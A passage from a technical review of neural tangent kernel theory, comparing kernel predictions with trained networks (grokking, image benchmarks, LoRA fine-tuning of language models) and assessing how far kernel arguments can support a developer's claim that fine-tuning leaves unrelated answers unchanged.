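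There seems to be no published measurement of kernel distance during language model pretraining. The nearest evidence comes from *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained language models of 124 million parameters and more on web text with six optimisers. The parameters and hidden states ended up far from where they started and differed considerably between optimisers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lazy training cannot explain their results. The final layer's part of the NTK consists of inner products between hidden states, so a fixed kernel is unlikely. It isn't strictly ruled out, because rotating all the hidden states together would leave those products unchanged.

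### Grokking, or why one reading is not enough

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. Their small networks, trained on arithmetic tasks, stayed near chance on new examples long after fitting the training data, then rather suddenly got them right. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by proposing that the network first trains lazily, fitting the data with its starting kernel. If that kernel suits the task poorly, the test error stays high until the features change.

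Their smallest example is a network with one hidden layer learning the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. Its starting kernel favours linear functions and needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic one, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 dimensions, and ignoring constants, grokking is therefore possible with between 100 and 10,000 training examples. In the experiment, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting a linear function, though the target has no linear part. The loss fell after one or two thousand passes, once the weights had turned towards the right direction.

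Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weights grew during training. That counts against earlier explanations in which grokking happens because weight decay shrinks the weights. When they changed only the multiplier on the output, a larger multiplier, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before generalisation, and a small enough one removed it. The multiplier also controlled the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, though they acknowledge that the dynamics under adaptive optimisers such as Adam remain poorly understood.

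Another of their experiments varied the task and kept the multiplier fixed. They computed the starting kernel on random inputs and used one of its eigenvectors as the labels. With the first eigenvector, which the kernel learns fastest, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from that amount of data.

Someone who measured the kernel when the training loss levelled off could have found it close to its starting value, with the linearised network closely matching the real one, and concluded that the run was lazy. Thousands of steps later, that conclusion would have been wrong. A low training loss is therefore no reason to stop measuring, and a result from one point in training does not carry over to the model after further training.

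*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) later supported the two-phase picture in simplified settings, deriving a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slower one that leads to the feature-learning solution. Measurements of the kernel also fit this picture. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found that while the network was overfitting, the NTK's eigenfunctions were spurious features that did not generalise. Later, the leading eigenfunctions lined up with the inputs that determine the answer.

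Other measurements do not show a clean switch. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that in image classification the NTK had moved far from its initial state before test performance began to rise. A large kernel distance therefore shows that the network has left the lazy regime, but not that it has learned anything useful for new inputs.

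Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured the hidden representations directly. They took the cloud of last-layer activations for each class and found the smallest number of random dimensions in which a plane could still separate the classes. This number, which they call the critical dimension, falls as the classes become easier to tell apart. If features stayed frozen until grokking began, it would stay flat until then. In their arithmetic and parity tasks, 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before grokking began. They conclude that representation learning is slow throughout, while the final layer adapts quickly to the training examples. But the 5% result is close to what Kumar and colleagues would predict, so the disagreement is partly about how strictly to interpret the lazy phase.

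They also re-examined a grokking result on handwritten digits, one of the cases Kumar and colleagues had used as support. The result depends on multiplying the starting weights by a factor of more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The representations were getting worse before the late improvement, and final accuracy was about 80%. A support vector machine, a much older method, reaches nearly 98% on the same task. Under ordinary training, the delay disappeared.

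*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* also finds that features change continuously in one-layer transformers. But *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), which uses different geometric measures on modular addition, reports long stable periods followed by a rapid reorganisation near the point of generalisation. This reorganisation is strongest in the deepest layer. Whether the change looks gradual seems to depend partly on the measure. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) suggest from a solvable model that the apparent change of regime may just be a fast process followed by a slow one, as in chemical kinetics.

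Loss curves alone also cannot establish whether a run stayed in the lazy regime. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), a run without grokking may be stuck in the lazy regime, may have learned good features early, or may have settled on features that do not generalise.

### More than one kind of feature learning

The debate over grokking treats training as either lazy or rich, perhaps with a transition between them. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that "rich" covers several different processes, which they separate by the geometry of the activation clouds. Their main quantity is manifold capacity, which is high when the classes remain separable in few random dimensions. It depends approximately on two properties of the clouds:

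capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

D is the effective dimension of each cloud, and R is its radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Clouds with D = 10 and R = 1 have a capacity of 0.2. One network might reduce D to 4, and another might halve R. Both would then have a capacity of 0.5 and could correctly be called "rich", but they would have changed their representations in different ways.

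Chou and colleagues found such differences in trained networks. The geometry passed through distinct stages during training, and networks with different degrees of feature learning used different strategies. The researchers also linked the geometry to how well image classifiers handle data unlike their training set. In the 2026 work on grokking, fully connected networks and transformers learned the same tasks, but the alignment between their class clouds changed in opposite directions.

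The researchers also compared capacity with more familiar measures on two-layer networks. They used the output scale to set five levels of feature learning and checked which measures ranked the five networks correctly. Test accuracy was almost the same for all five. The change in the weights and the alignment between the NTK and the labels separated some of the networks early in training but ranked them in the wrong order later. Capacity ranked all five correctly throughout. The test used synthetic data, the same group had developed the capacity measure, and the comparison did not include kernel distance.

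Capacity can't replace the kernel in the developer's case, because it needs inputs sorted into classes and describes the activations in one layer, not the influence of one input on another. But it takes much less computation, so the developer could track the activations on weapons questions at every saved copy and recompute the kernel wherever their geometry shifts.

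## Comparing the kernel's predictions with what trained networks do

If the kernel changed during fine-tuning, the developer knows that an assumption of the theory failed, but not how wrong the theory's predictions are. Researchers have measured that error by comparing the kernel's predictions with the trained networks it is supposed to describe. The results depend heavily on the architecture, the task and how carefully the researchers tuned the kernel and the networks.

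### Accuracy on small photographs

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an algorithm that made it feasible to compute the exact kernel of a convolutional network with pooling for a full image data set, which researchers had thought would take too much computation. The team ran it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and compared the kernels with real networks of 1,024 channels per layer. To stay close to the theory, they trained the networks with squared loss and without weight decay or data augmentation.

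Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the final layer, so the output depends much less on where an object appears. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
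| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, ten points above the previous best for a fixed kernel and about six below the best network. The kernels beat the networks at small depths, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data, which exaggerates the kernel's lead over it. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that theories of the kernel regime probably cannot fully explain.

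Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, then varied the training method on the same benchmark. These are their accuracies, in percent, for networks in the kernel theory's parametrisation:

| Architecture | NTK | One network, small steps | Average of 64 such networks | One network with weight decay, large steps and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58 | 46 | 58 | 55 |
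| Convolutional, no pooling | 67 | 61 | 71 | 77 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 77 | 81 | 85 | 82 |

A fully connected network was 12 points less accurate than its kernel, but averaging the predictions of 64 such networks closed the gap. Most of the deficit therefore came from random variation in the starting weights, which kernel regression does not have. For the convolutional networks, averaging raised accuracy above the kernel's. Large learning rates and weight decay, which break the correspondence with the kernel, also helped. In convolutional networks without pooling, these two practices and early stopping together turned a six-point deficit into a lead of more than ten points.

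### Were the kernels given a fair test?

Defenders of the kernel theory can reply that researchers have tuned networks much more than kernels, and Lee and colleagues found evidence for this. Whitening the images, which reduces the correlations between pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within one or two points of the network's. They also found that, in single precision, rounding errors can swamp the smallest eigenvalues of a pooled kernel when there are about 10,000 examples or more. Some early kernel results may therefore understate what the method can do.

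Poor conditioning also makes a linearised network with pooling a bad approximation of the exact kernel. Pooling widens the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. After more than 10 million steps, the linearised network still classified fewer than 90% of its training images correctly, and its test accuracy was about 70%, below the exact kernel's.

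Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, favoured the networks. With augmentation and the other practices, the three architectures reached 69%, 86% and 87%, against 62%, 71% and 84% for their NTKs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the kernels. A kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of images, so Lee and colleagues averaged many predictors, each fitted to one augmented copy of the data, instead of fitting one kernel to all the copies.

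Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, removed that restriction by spreading the computation over many machines. They used conjugate gradients instead of inverting the matrix. This method improves an approximate solution step by step and only has to multiply the matrix by vectors. At five million examples, the matrix took up about 100 terabytes. With the training set enlarged 20-fold by augmentation, a kernel reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10, the record for a pure kernel method at the time. Chizat and colleagues' widened networks reached about the same accuracy with ordinary training, but the best networks, pretrained on other images, had already passed 99%.

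Kernels do worse on harder images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7% accuracy. The full ImageNet benchmark has only 1.2 million training images, but its 1,000 classes and higher resolution require much more computation. Samarin and colleagues also found larger gaps between real and linearised networks on harder images.

Kernels remain a good option for medium-sized scientific data sets. Adlam and colleagues got results on protein sequences and small molecules that were competitive with the best methods of the time. None of these comparisons involves a language model, so they are weak evidence about the developer's chat model.

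### How the error falls with more data

Accuracy at 50,000 images does not show which method would be more accurate at 50 million. To measure how error changes with more data, Adlam and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a set of images drawn from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. For three different kernels, the squared error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was larger for more elaborate kernels and when test images were more like the training images.

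Networks and kernels both follow power laws, but their exponents may differ. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran studied this question in 2022, and *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) cites them for the finding that the NTK does not predict the scaling laws of finite networks well. Geiger and colleagues' results on handwritten digits also suggest this. At the rates they found, the ratio of a lazy network's error to a feature-learning network's error doubles every time the data grows 64-fold, so a small gap on a benchmark can become a large one at the scale where developers train.

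*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews theoretical learning curves that fit practice poorly. One result, by Chen and colleagues, is that when a wide network in the kernel regime starts from independent normal weights, its error falls no faster than N^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. Here N is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. At that rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions would take about 20 times as much data. The network's random starting function causes the slow rate, and starting the output at zero avoids it.

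In a fixed number of dimensions, kernel regression that fits noisy labels exactly generally fails to converge to the true function, however much data it gets. Yet networks used in practice often fit their training data almost perfectly and still generalise. Exact kernel fits can also generalise in high dimensions, so the theory conflicts most with practice on simple, low-dimensional problems.

### Adding a layer

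The theory also predicts how a network's error changes with depth. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial data in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates each and generated the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They trained networks with 10,000 neurons per layer on two thirds of the data, using a small learning rate for 3,000 or 6,000 passes, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

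| Method | Error with one hidden layer | Error with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian-process kernel of the untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The second layer reduced the network's error by about 7% but barely changed the kernel's. The network's error was about three times the kernel's. Liu and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between wide networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

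Their data favour the kernel as much as any data could, because the kernel that generated the labels is the best possible predictor of them. Its low error is therefore unsurprising, but the theory still predicts that a wide network should come close to it. Part of the network's excess error may be left over from its random starting function. Under the theory's own scaling, the variance formula for that leftover implies it can raise the error by a factor of at most √2, to about 0.09. The rest must have another cause. The kernel may have changed during training, or the networks may not have finished learning the patterns with small eigenvalues.

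Liu and colleagues also argue that the Gaussian-process kernel doing as well as the NTK counts against the theory, since that kernel describes a network that has not learned anything. This argument is weaker because regression with the Gaussian-process kernel does learn from the labels, and corresponds to training only the last layer. This kernel also usually did better than the NTK in Lee and colleagues' image experiments, so a close result here is not surprising.

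### Training speed, uncertainty and forgetting

Wenger and colleagues tested three promises that the kernel theory seems to make to practitioners.

If a network is nearly linear in its parameters, methods that use the curvature of the loss should train it much faster than gradient descent. Natural gradient descent, for example, rescales each step so that in the kernel regime all error patterns shrink at the same rate. Theorists have proved that convergence is fast if the starting kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive and the network's gradients change little within the region that training might reach. Wenger and colleagues checked both conditions. The eigenvalue condition held in even the narrowest image networks they tried, and in fully connected networks with about 500 neurons or more.

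The condition on the gradients did not hold in any case, even for a network with one hidden layer of 10 million neurons and only 16 training examples. For a residual image network trained on 400 photographs, the measured value was many orders of magnitude above the condition's limit, and it rose further with more data. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for fast training, so the method might still train such networks quickly.

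Their test of uncertainty used contextual bandits, problems in which a system repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that choice. A common rule is to pick the action with the highest value of

predicted reward + γ × uncertainty

where γ controls how much the system explores. Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and action B has 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 1 the scores are 0.75 and 0.4, so the system picks A. With γ = 100 they are 5.7 and 10.3, so it picks B, simply because it knows less about it.

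Kernel theory gives a value with a proven guarantee for γ, which controls how much the system explores. Wenger and colleagues found that this value quickly becomes very large, even for networks with three layers, so the system explores almost all the time. On standard benchmarks it often did no better than choosing at random, and making the network ten times wider did not help. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, though finding it took trial runs. Estimating the scale of the uncertainty from the data worked almost as well. Both of these better versions still used the empirical NTK to compute the uncertainty, so the poor results came from the theory's rule for γ.

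Forgetting, the loss of performance on old tasks when a network trains on new ones, bears directly on the developer's claim that training on transcripts leaves other answers alone. In the kernel regime, wide networks should forget less because their weights barely move. Wenger and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on sequences of tasks and recorded how far accuracy on each task fell from its peak. For a network with one hidden layer trained on rotated handwritten digits, forgetting decreased with width and the relative change in the weights approached zero, as predicted.

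In ten-layer residual networks trained on photographs, by contrast, extra width did not reduce forgetting when the networks trained to high accuracy on each task. Their weights still moved a long way at widths beyond those used in practice. Wider networks did forget less when each task got only a few passes through the data, but mainly because they had learned less to begin with.

### Targets that defeat every fixed kernel

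Better tuning might close some of the measured gaps, but it can't close one that theorists have proved. One of the simplest examples has a target that depends on a single hidden direction:

y = g(β · x)

The input x has 100 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β is an unknown direction of length 1. Suppose that the curve g is half linear and half cubic:

g(z) = ( z + h(z) ) / √2, where h(z) = (z³ − 3z) / √6

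The two parts are uncorrelated and each accounts for half of the variance of y. A fully connected network's NTK has trouble with the cubic part for the following reasons:

1. For inputs of equal length, the kernel depends only on the angle between them, so it treats every direction alike. Normal inputs in 100 dimensions have nearly equal lengths.
2. It therefore gives the same eigenvalue to all polynomials of one degree, whichever direction they vary along. There are 100 independent linear ones, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones.
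3. The kernel's capacity to learn N components from N examples goes to the large eigenvalues first. Whatever reaches the cubic polynomials is spread evenly over all 171,600, although the target contains only one of them.

With 10,000 examples, the kernel can learn the linear half of the target but at most 6% of the cubic component. According to Li and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues proved a general version in 2021 for smooth kernels of this type and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If N grows as d^γ, where γ is not a whole number, the kernel learns only the part of the target that polynomials of degree up to γ can express. No other weighting of the kernel's scores does better. The result agrees with Winther's much earlier estimate for Gaussian processes.

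A network that can turn its neurons towards β has an easier task, because β is only 100 numbers. If the network's output starts near zero, the first gradient step moves each neuron's incoming weights roughly along the average of y·x over the training data, multiplied by a number specific to that neuron. For this target, the expected value of y·x is 0.71 β. With 10,000 examples, the random error in all the other directions together is about 0.1, so the cosine of the angle between the average and β is about 0.99. With 1,000 examples, the cosine is still about 0.91. After a large enough step, the hidden features vary mainly along β, and the output layer only has to fit a curve in one variable.

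Ba and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea. They let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion, took one gradient step on the first layer, and then fitted the output layer by regression with a penalty on large weights. The updated weights had a leading direction partly aligned with β. With a large learning rate, the error for some targets fell below the lower bound for kernels in that setting.

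The argument depends on g having a linear part. If g(z) were z² − 1, the average of y·x would be close to zero, and the first step would give almost no information about β. Training would need more data or more steps to find the direction. How much more depends on the target, and a gap of this kind may not be large.

A short counting argument extends the lower bound to every fixed kernel. After training on N inputs, kernel regression outputs a weighted sum of the same N functions, one for each training input, whatever the target. Suppose the target is a parity, the product of 4 of an input's 100 coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. There are 3,921,225 such products, all uncorrelated with one another if the inputs are uniformly random. Averaged over these targets, weighted sums of N functions can capture at most a fraction N/3,921,225 of the variance. With 100,000 examples, no fixed kernel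 can capture more than 2.6% on average.

Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns such sparse parities under particular input distributions where methods with fixed features fail. Gradient descent also does poorly on uniformly random inputs. In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li had proved for a broader class of functions that a three-layer residual network can reach a much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples.

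These theorems show that such targets exist, but not that photographs or text resemble them. When a kernel suits the target, the advantage of learning features can disappear. Li and colleagues compare two kernels whose eigenvalues fall at the same rate, using sin(2πx) as the target. The target is an eigenfunction of the first kernel, and that kernel's error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For the second kernel, the target is a combination of many eigenfunctions, and the error falls as N^(−0.75). Ignoring constants, the first kernel's error is a tenth of the second's at 10,000 examples.

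### Why a fixed kernel gains so little from pretraining

Kernel theory seems to differ most from practice on pretraining. Developers routinely train a model on one task and then fine-tune it on another with much less data. A 2021 forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, argued that infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime cannot benefit from this, because their neurons compute the same functions after pretraining as before. A useful feature such as a car detector would have to be there at random initialisation.

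John Wentworth objected in the comments that a representation can change even if no single neuron changes much. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.01, a combination that gives each a weight of 0.01, with signs matched to the changes, shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Interpretability researchers often look for features in such combinations. Wentworth added that pretraining also moves the starting point for fine-tuning, which affects the solution that fine-tuning reaches when the data allow more than one.

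The post's author conceded in reply that some combinations change, but argued that almost none do. With random signs, the same changes would mostly cancel and leave a shift of about 0.01. The author also stopped claiming that transfer is impossible and claimed instead that it is as weak as it can be, because the kernel, which determines all further learning, is unchanged.

The earlier formula for a fully trained network shows how weak, with the pretrained function g in place of the random starting function. If a stands for the weights K⁻¹ k(x), fine-tuning to the end on labels y gives:

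output at x = a · y + ( g(x) − a · g(X) )

The first term is the function the network would have learned from scratch if its starting output were zero. Pretraining contributes only the bracketed term, which is the part of the old function that the fine-tuning examples do not determine.

With the weights from the earlier worked example, (0.67, 0.27), if g equals 0.2 and 0.4 on the two fine-tuning examples and 0.8 at the new input, then a · g(X) is 0.24 and the bracket is 0.56.

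| New task | Correct output | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old task | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Old task with the sign reversed | −0.8 | −0.24 | 0.32 |

In the kernel limit, pretraining removes the error if the new task is the same as the old one, and doubles it if the new task reverses the sign of the targets. A network that had learned a feature for the old task could handle the reversal by changing the sign of one output weight. Wentworth was right that the starting point matters, but a pretrained starting point carries over the old answers, not a better way of comparing inputs. Yang and Hu's result on pretraining in a kernel limit supports the post on this point.

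Wentworth found one study, by Maddox and colleagues, that seemed to show transfer with the NTK. The post's author read it and reported that the researchers had trained a network normally before computing the kernel, and had noted that this initial training was useful for learning good representations. Their kernel therefore contained features learned from data, as would a kernel that the developer computed from the finished chat model.

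## Finding the cases where the kernel description still works

The proofs that fixed kernels fail on some targets apply to kernels chosen before seeing the target. They don't cover a kernel computed from a trained network, because training has already adapted it to the target. Most of the kernel theory's recent successes use kernels from trained networks, so they are weak evidence for the infinite-width kernel of an untrained network. To judge one of these results, a reader needs to know which weights the kernel was computed from.

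### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, computed the empirical NTK of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, at its pretrained weights. They compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning on 14 text-classification tasks, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. Each task took the form of a gap to fill. After a film review, for example, the prompt might add "It was" and a blank, and the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" gave its answer. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class, in percent:

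| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Topic of news articles | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 |

On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. But a kernel can solve a task that the network solves in another way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether training had followed the kernel. They required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries to change during fine-tuning by an average relative distance below 2. Only eight tasks consistently passed every test. The researchers chose these generous thresholds by hand; an entry that doubles has moved by a relative distance of only 1. The news-topic task failed under Adam,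 although the kernel solved it, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

Their theorem shows that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit if the error signal on the new task before fine-tuning goes to zero as the pretrained models get wider. The error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. A model that is already nearly right does not have to change much. Good prompts help because they turn the task into one that pretraining covered. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points short of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. The weak results in the table are consistent with this, since the prompt for question types was a bare colon and the one for sentence pairs sometimes produced ungrammatical text.

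The optimiser matters too. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which early in training moves every parameter by about the same amount, in the direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues proved that the matching kernel is then

K(x, x′) = g(x) · sign(g(x′))

where x′ is the training input. Suppose a model with two parameters has the gradient (1, −0.1) on a transcript and (0.1, 1) on a weapons question. The ordinary NTK between them is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the transcript leaves the weapons answer alone. The sign kernel is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so a step with Adam changes it. A developer who trains with Adam and reports the ordinary NTK has computed the wrong kernel. Even the sign kernel applies only early on. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

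### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and rank 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. One of the two starts at zero and the other at random, so the model is initially unchanged. The gradient for the zero matrix is then a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is large enough. The theorem is useful only where full fine-tuning follows a kernel.

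*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) treats both methods as linear problems around W₀. Expanding the product shows what the linear version of LoRA leaves out:

(B₀ + ΔB)(A₀ + ΔA) − B₀A₀ = B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA

The linear problem omits the term ΔB ΔA. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) includes it as a separate "multiplicative" update in its analysis of how LoRA changes features. If A and B are single numbers with A₀ = 1 and B₀ = 0, the omitted term is 1% of the linear term when A changes by 0.01 and equal to it when A changes by 1.

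*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports some direct measurements on larger models. It tracked approximate kernels of two chat models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen3, while LoRA tuned them to judge the sentiment of financial texts. The cosine between the starting kernel and the later one stayed above 0.99. The kernel's size changed, but that by itself affects only the speed of training. The paper also proves that if the cosine stays above 1 − ε, the remaining error in the outputs' rate of change is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) of the largest rate that the starting kernel's norm allows, which is 14% at a cosine of 0.99.

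Researchers used the starting kernel to pick extra training examples from a general collection. Adding these examples raised the two models' average scores on specialist tasks by 8.7 and 5.1 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 points from the specialist data alone, though randomly chosen examples also helped. The ranking can be useful even if some individual scores are wrong, but the developer's safety claim depends on accurate individual scores. Even with a cosine of 0.99, the score between a transcript and a weapons question can rise from 0 to 0.14.

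Such arguments sometimes use the kernel of a randomly initialized network instead of the pretrained network's kernel. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) derives the kernels of full and low-rank fine-tuning for infinitely wide layers with random weights, then cites observations that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. Those observations could be correct without justifying the derivation, because a random network's kernel contains nothing learned in pretraining.

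A developer can also push the run towards the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. For squared loss and gradient descent, they proved a bound on the gap between the model and its linearised version, though the bound keeps growing with training time. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, cross-entropy and AdamW. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, they found:

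| Strength of penalty | Distance moved by the weights | Divergence from the linearised model's predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |

A moderate penalty thus removed about a third of the divergence without reducing accuracy. The results for film-review sentiment were less consistent. A penalty of 10 reduced the divergence only from 0.54 to 0.43, and weak penalties between 0.1 and 1 made it slightly larger than with no penalty, so the gap still needs to be measured when a penalty is used.

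### Freezing the kernel partway through training

A kernel that moves early in a run may settle later. From then on dr/dt = −K r has a constant K again, and the solution is as simple as before, because the derivation never used the fact that the weights were random or that training had just begun. If the kernel stays at K* from time t* onward, the errors follow

r(t) = e^(−K*(t − t*)) r(t*)

The outputs at t* take the place of the initial outputs. Everything that happened earlier matters only through K* and those outputs.

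Suppose the kernel from the two-example calculation, [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], settles at [[3, −1], [−1, 3]]. Opposite errors then shrink at rate 4 instead of 0.5, so 2% of them remains after one unit of time instead of 61%. They also shrink faster than equal errors, whereas under the starting kernel they shrank more slowly. This helps to explain how Fort and colleagues could linearise an image network after 30 passes through the training data without losing accuracy.

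Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) applied the idea to particle physics in *The proton structure one mode at a time*. Physicists describe a proton by functions that give the momentum carried by its quarks and gluons, and some groups fit these functions to scattering data with a small neural network. The network here was far from infinitely wide, with hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons and 763 parameters. They trained 120 copies with plain gradient descent on artificial data for 2,968 measurements, generated from known functions so they could check the answers. The empirical kernel's eigenvalues changed quickly at first, as new ones grew large enough to matter. After this rich phase, the leading eigenvalues stayed nearly constant.

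Chiefa and colleagues froze each network's kernel at step 15,000 of 20,000 and used it to solve the training equation, starting from fresh random networks. The solution generally agreed with the trained networks after 50, 700 and 20,000 steps, and at the end both recovered the true functions within their uncertainties. For one of the eight functions, the uncertainty was wrong at small momentum fractions. The solution needed only about 30 of the roughly 106 available error patterns. When they extended it to the equivalent of 10 million steps, the fit became much worse, because the slowest patterns mostly carry noise.

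A kernel frozen at the random start also worked, with mild deviations, so the rich phase mattered less in the standard setup than one might expect. With much smaller starting weights, however, the loss stalled on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, typically after 2,500 steps in one setting and 5,400 with still smaller weights, while much of the kernel's spectrum grew by several orders of magnitude. The group's earlier and simpler analysis, *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), also had such a plateau, and there the frozen-kernel solution reached the answer much sooner than the trained network did. A kernel taken after the drop describes the steps that follow but gives no information about the plateau before it.

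### Reading features from the kernel of a trained network

The empirical NTK hypothesis is that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training reproduces the function the network has learned, even if training was far from lazy. This requires more than the kernel becoming constant late in training. If the kernel is constant from time t* on, the final function is the network's function at t* plus a kernel correction for the remaining errors. Regression from zero gives the same result only if the function at t* already equals the kernel regression fit to its own values on the training inputs. Several groups have tested the hypothesis and found support in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

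Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses the kernel to identify features, not to test the hypothesis. Each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to every input, and so does a feature, so the two can be compared directly. Lin stresses that the networks are not in the lazy regime and that the method is a conjecture suggested by the theory.

The clearest test is addition modulo 29, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 29. A network with 512 hidden neurons groks this task, and researchers know the algorithm it learns. The network represents a and b as waves of 14 frequencies, then combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of these four families of waves spans 28 dimensions. The trained network's kernel had a leading block of 56 eigenvectors, then a second block of 56 with smaller eigenvalues. The leading block's overlap with the waves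 in a was 27.5 out of a possible 28, and the second block's overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8.

A one-layer transformer solves the same task with only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In the run Lin analysed, they were 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights, and the leading eigenvectors matched waves at those two frequencies, scoring 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, while random directions scored at most 0.16.

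Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 18 layers, using 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories. For one weight matrix per layer, Lin computed the kernel's 25 leading eigenvectors and looked for those that best tracked 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a plural. The score was the probability that an example with the property ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Lin compared these eigenvectors with the 25 directions along which each layer's activations vary most. The eigenvectors scored higher on 13 of the 14 properties, including nouns (0.99 against 0.96) and plurals (0.80 against 0.72), and lower on the third person (0.84 against 0.86). The average lead was only about 0.03, and the evidence is correlational, since Lin did not test whether altering these directions changes what the model writes.

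### Qualitative predictions outside the lazy regime

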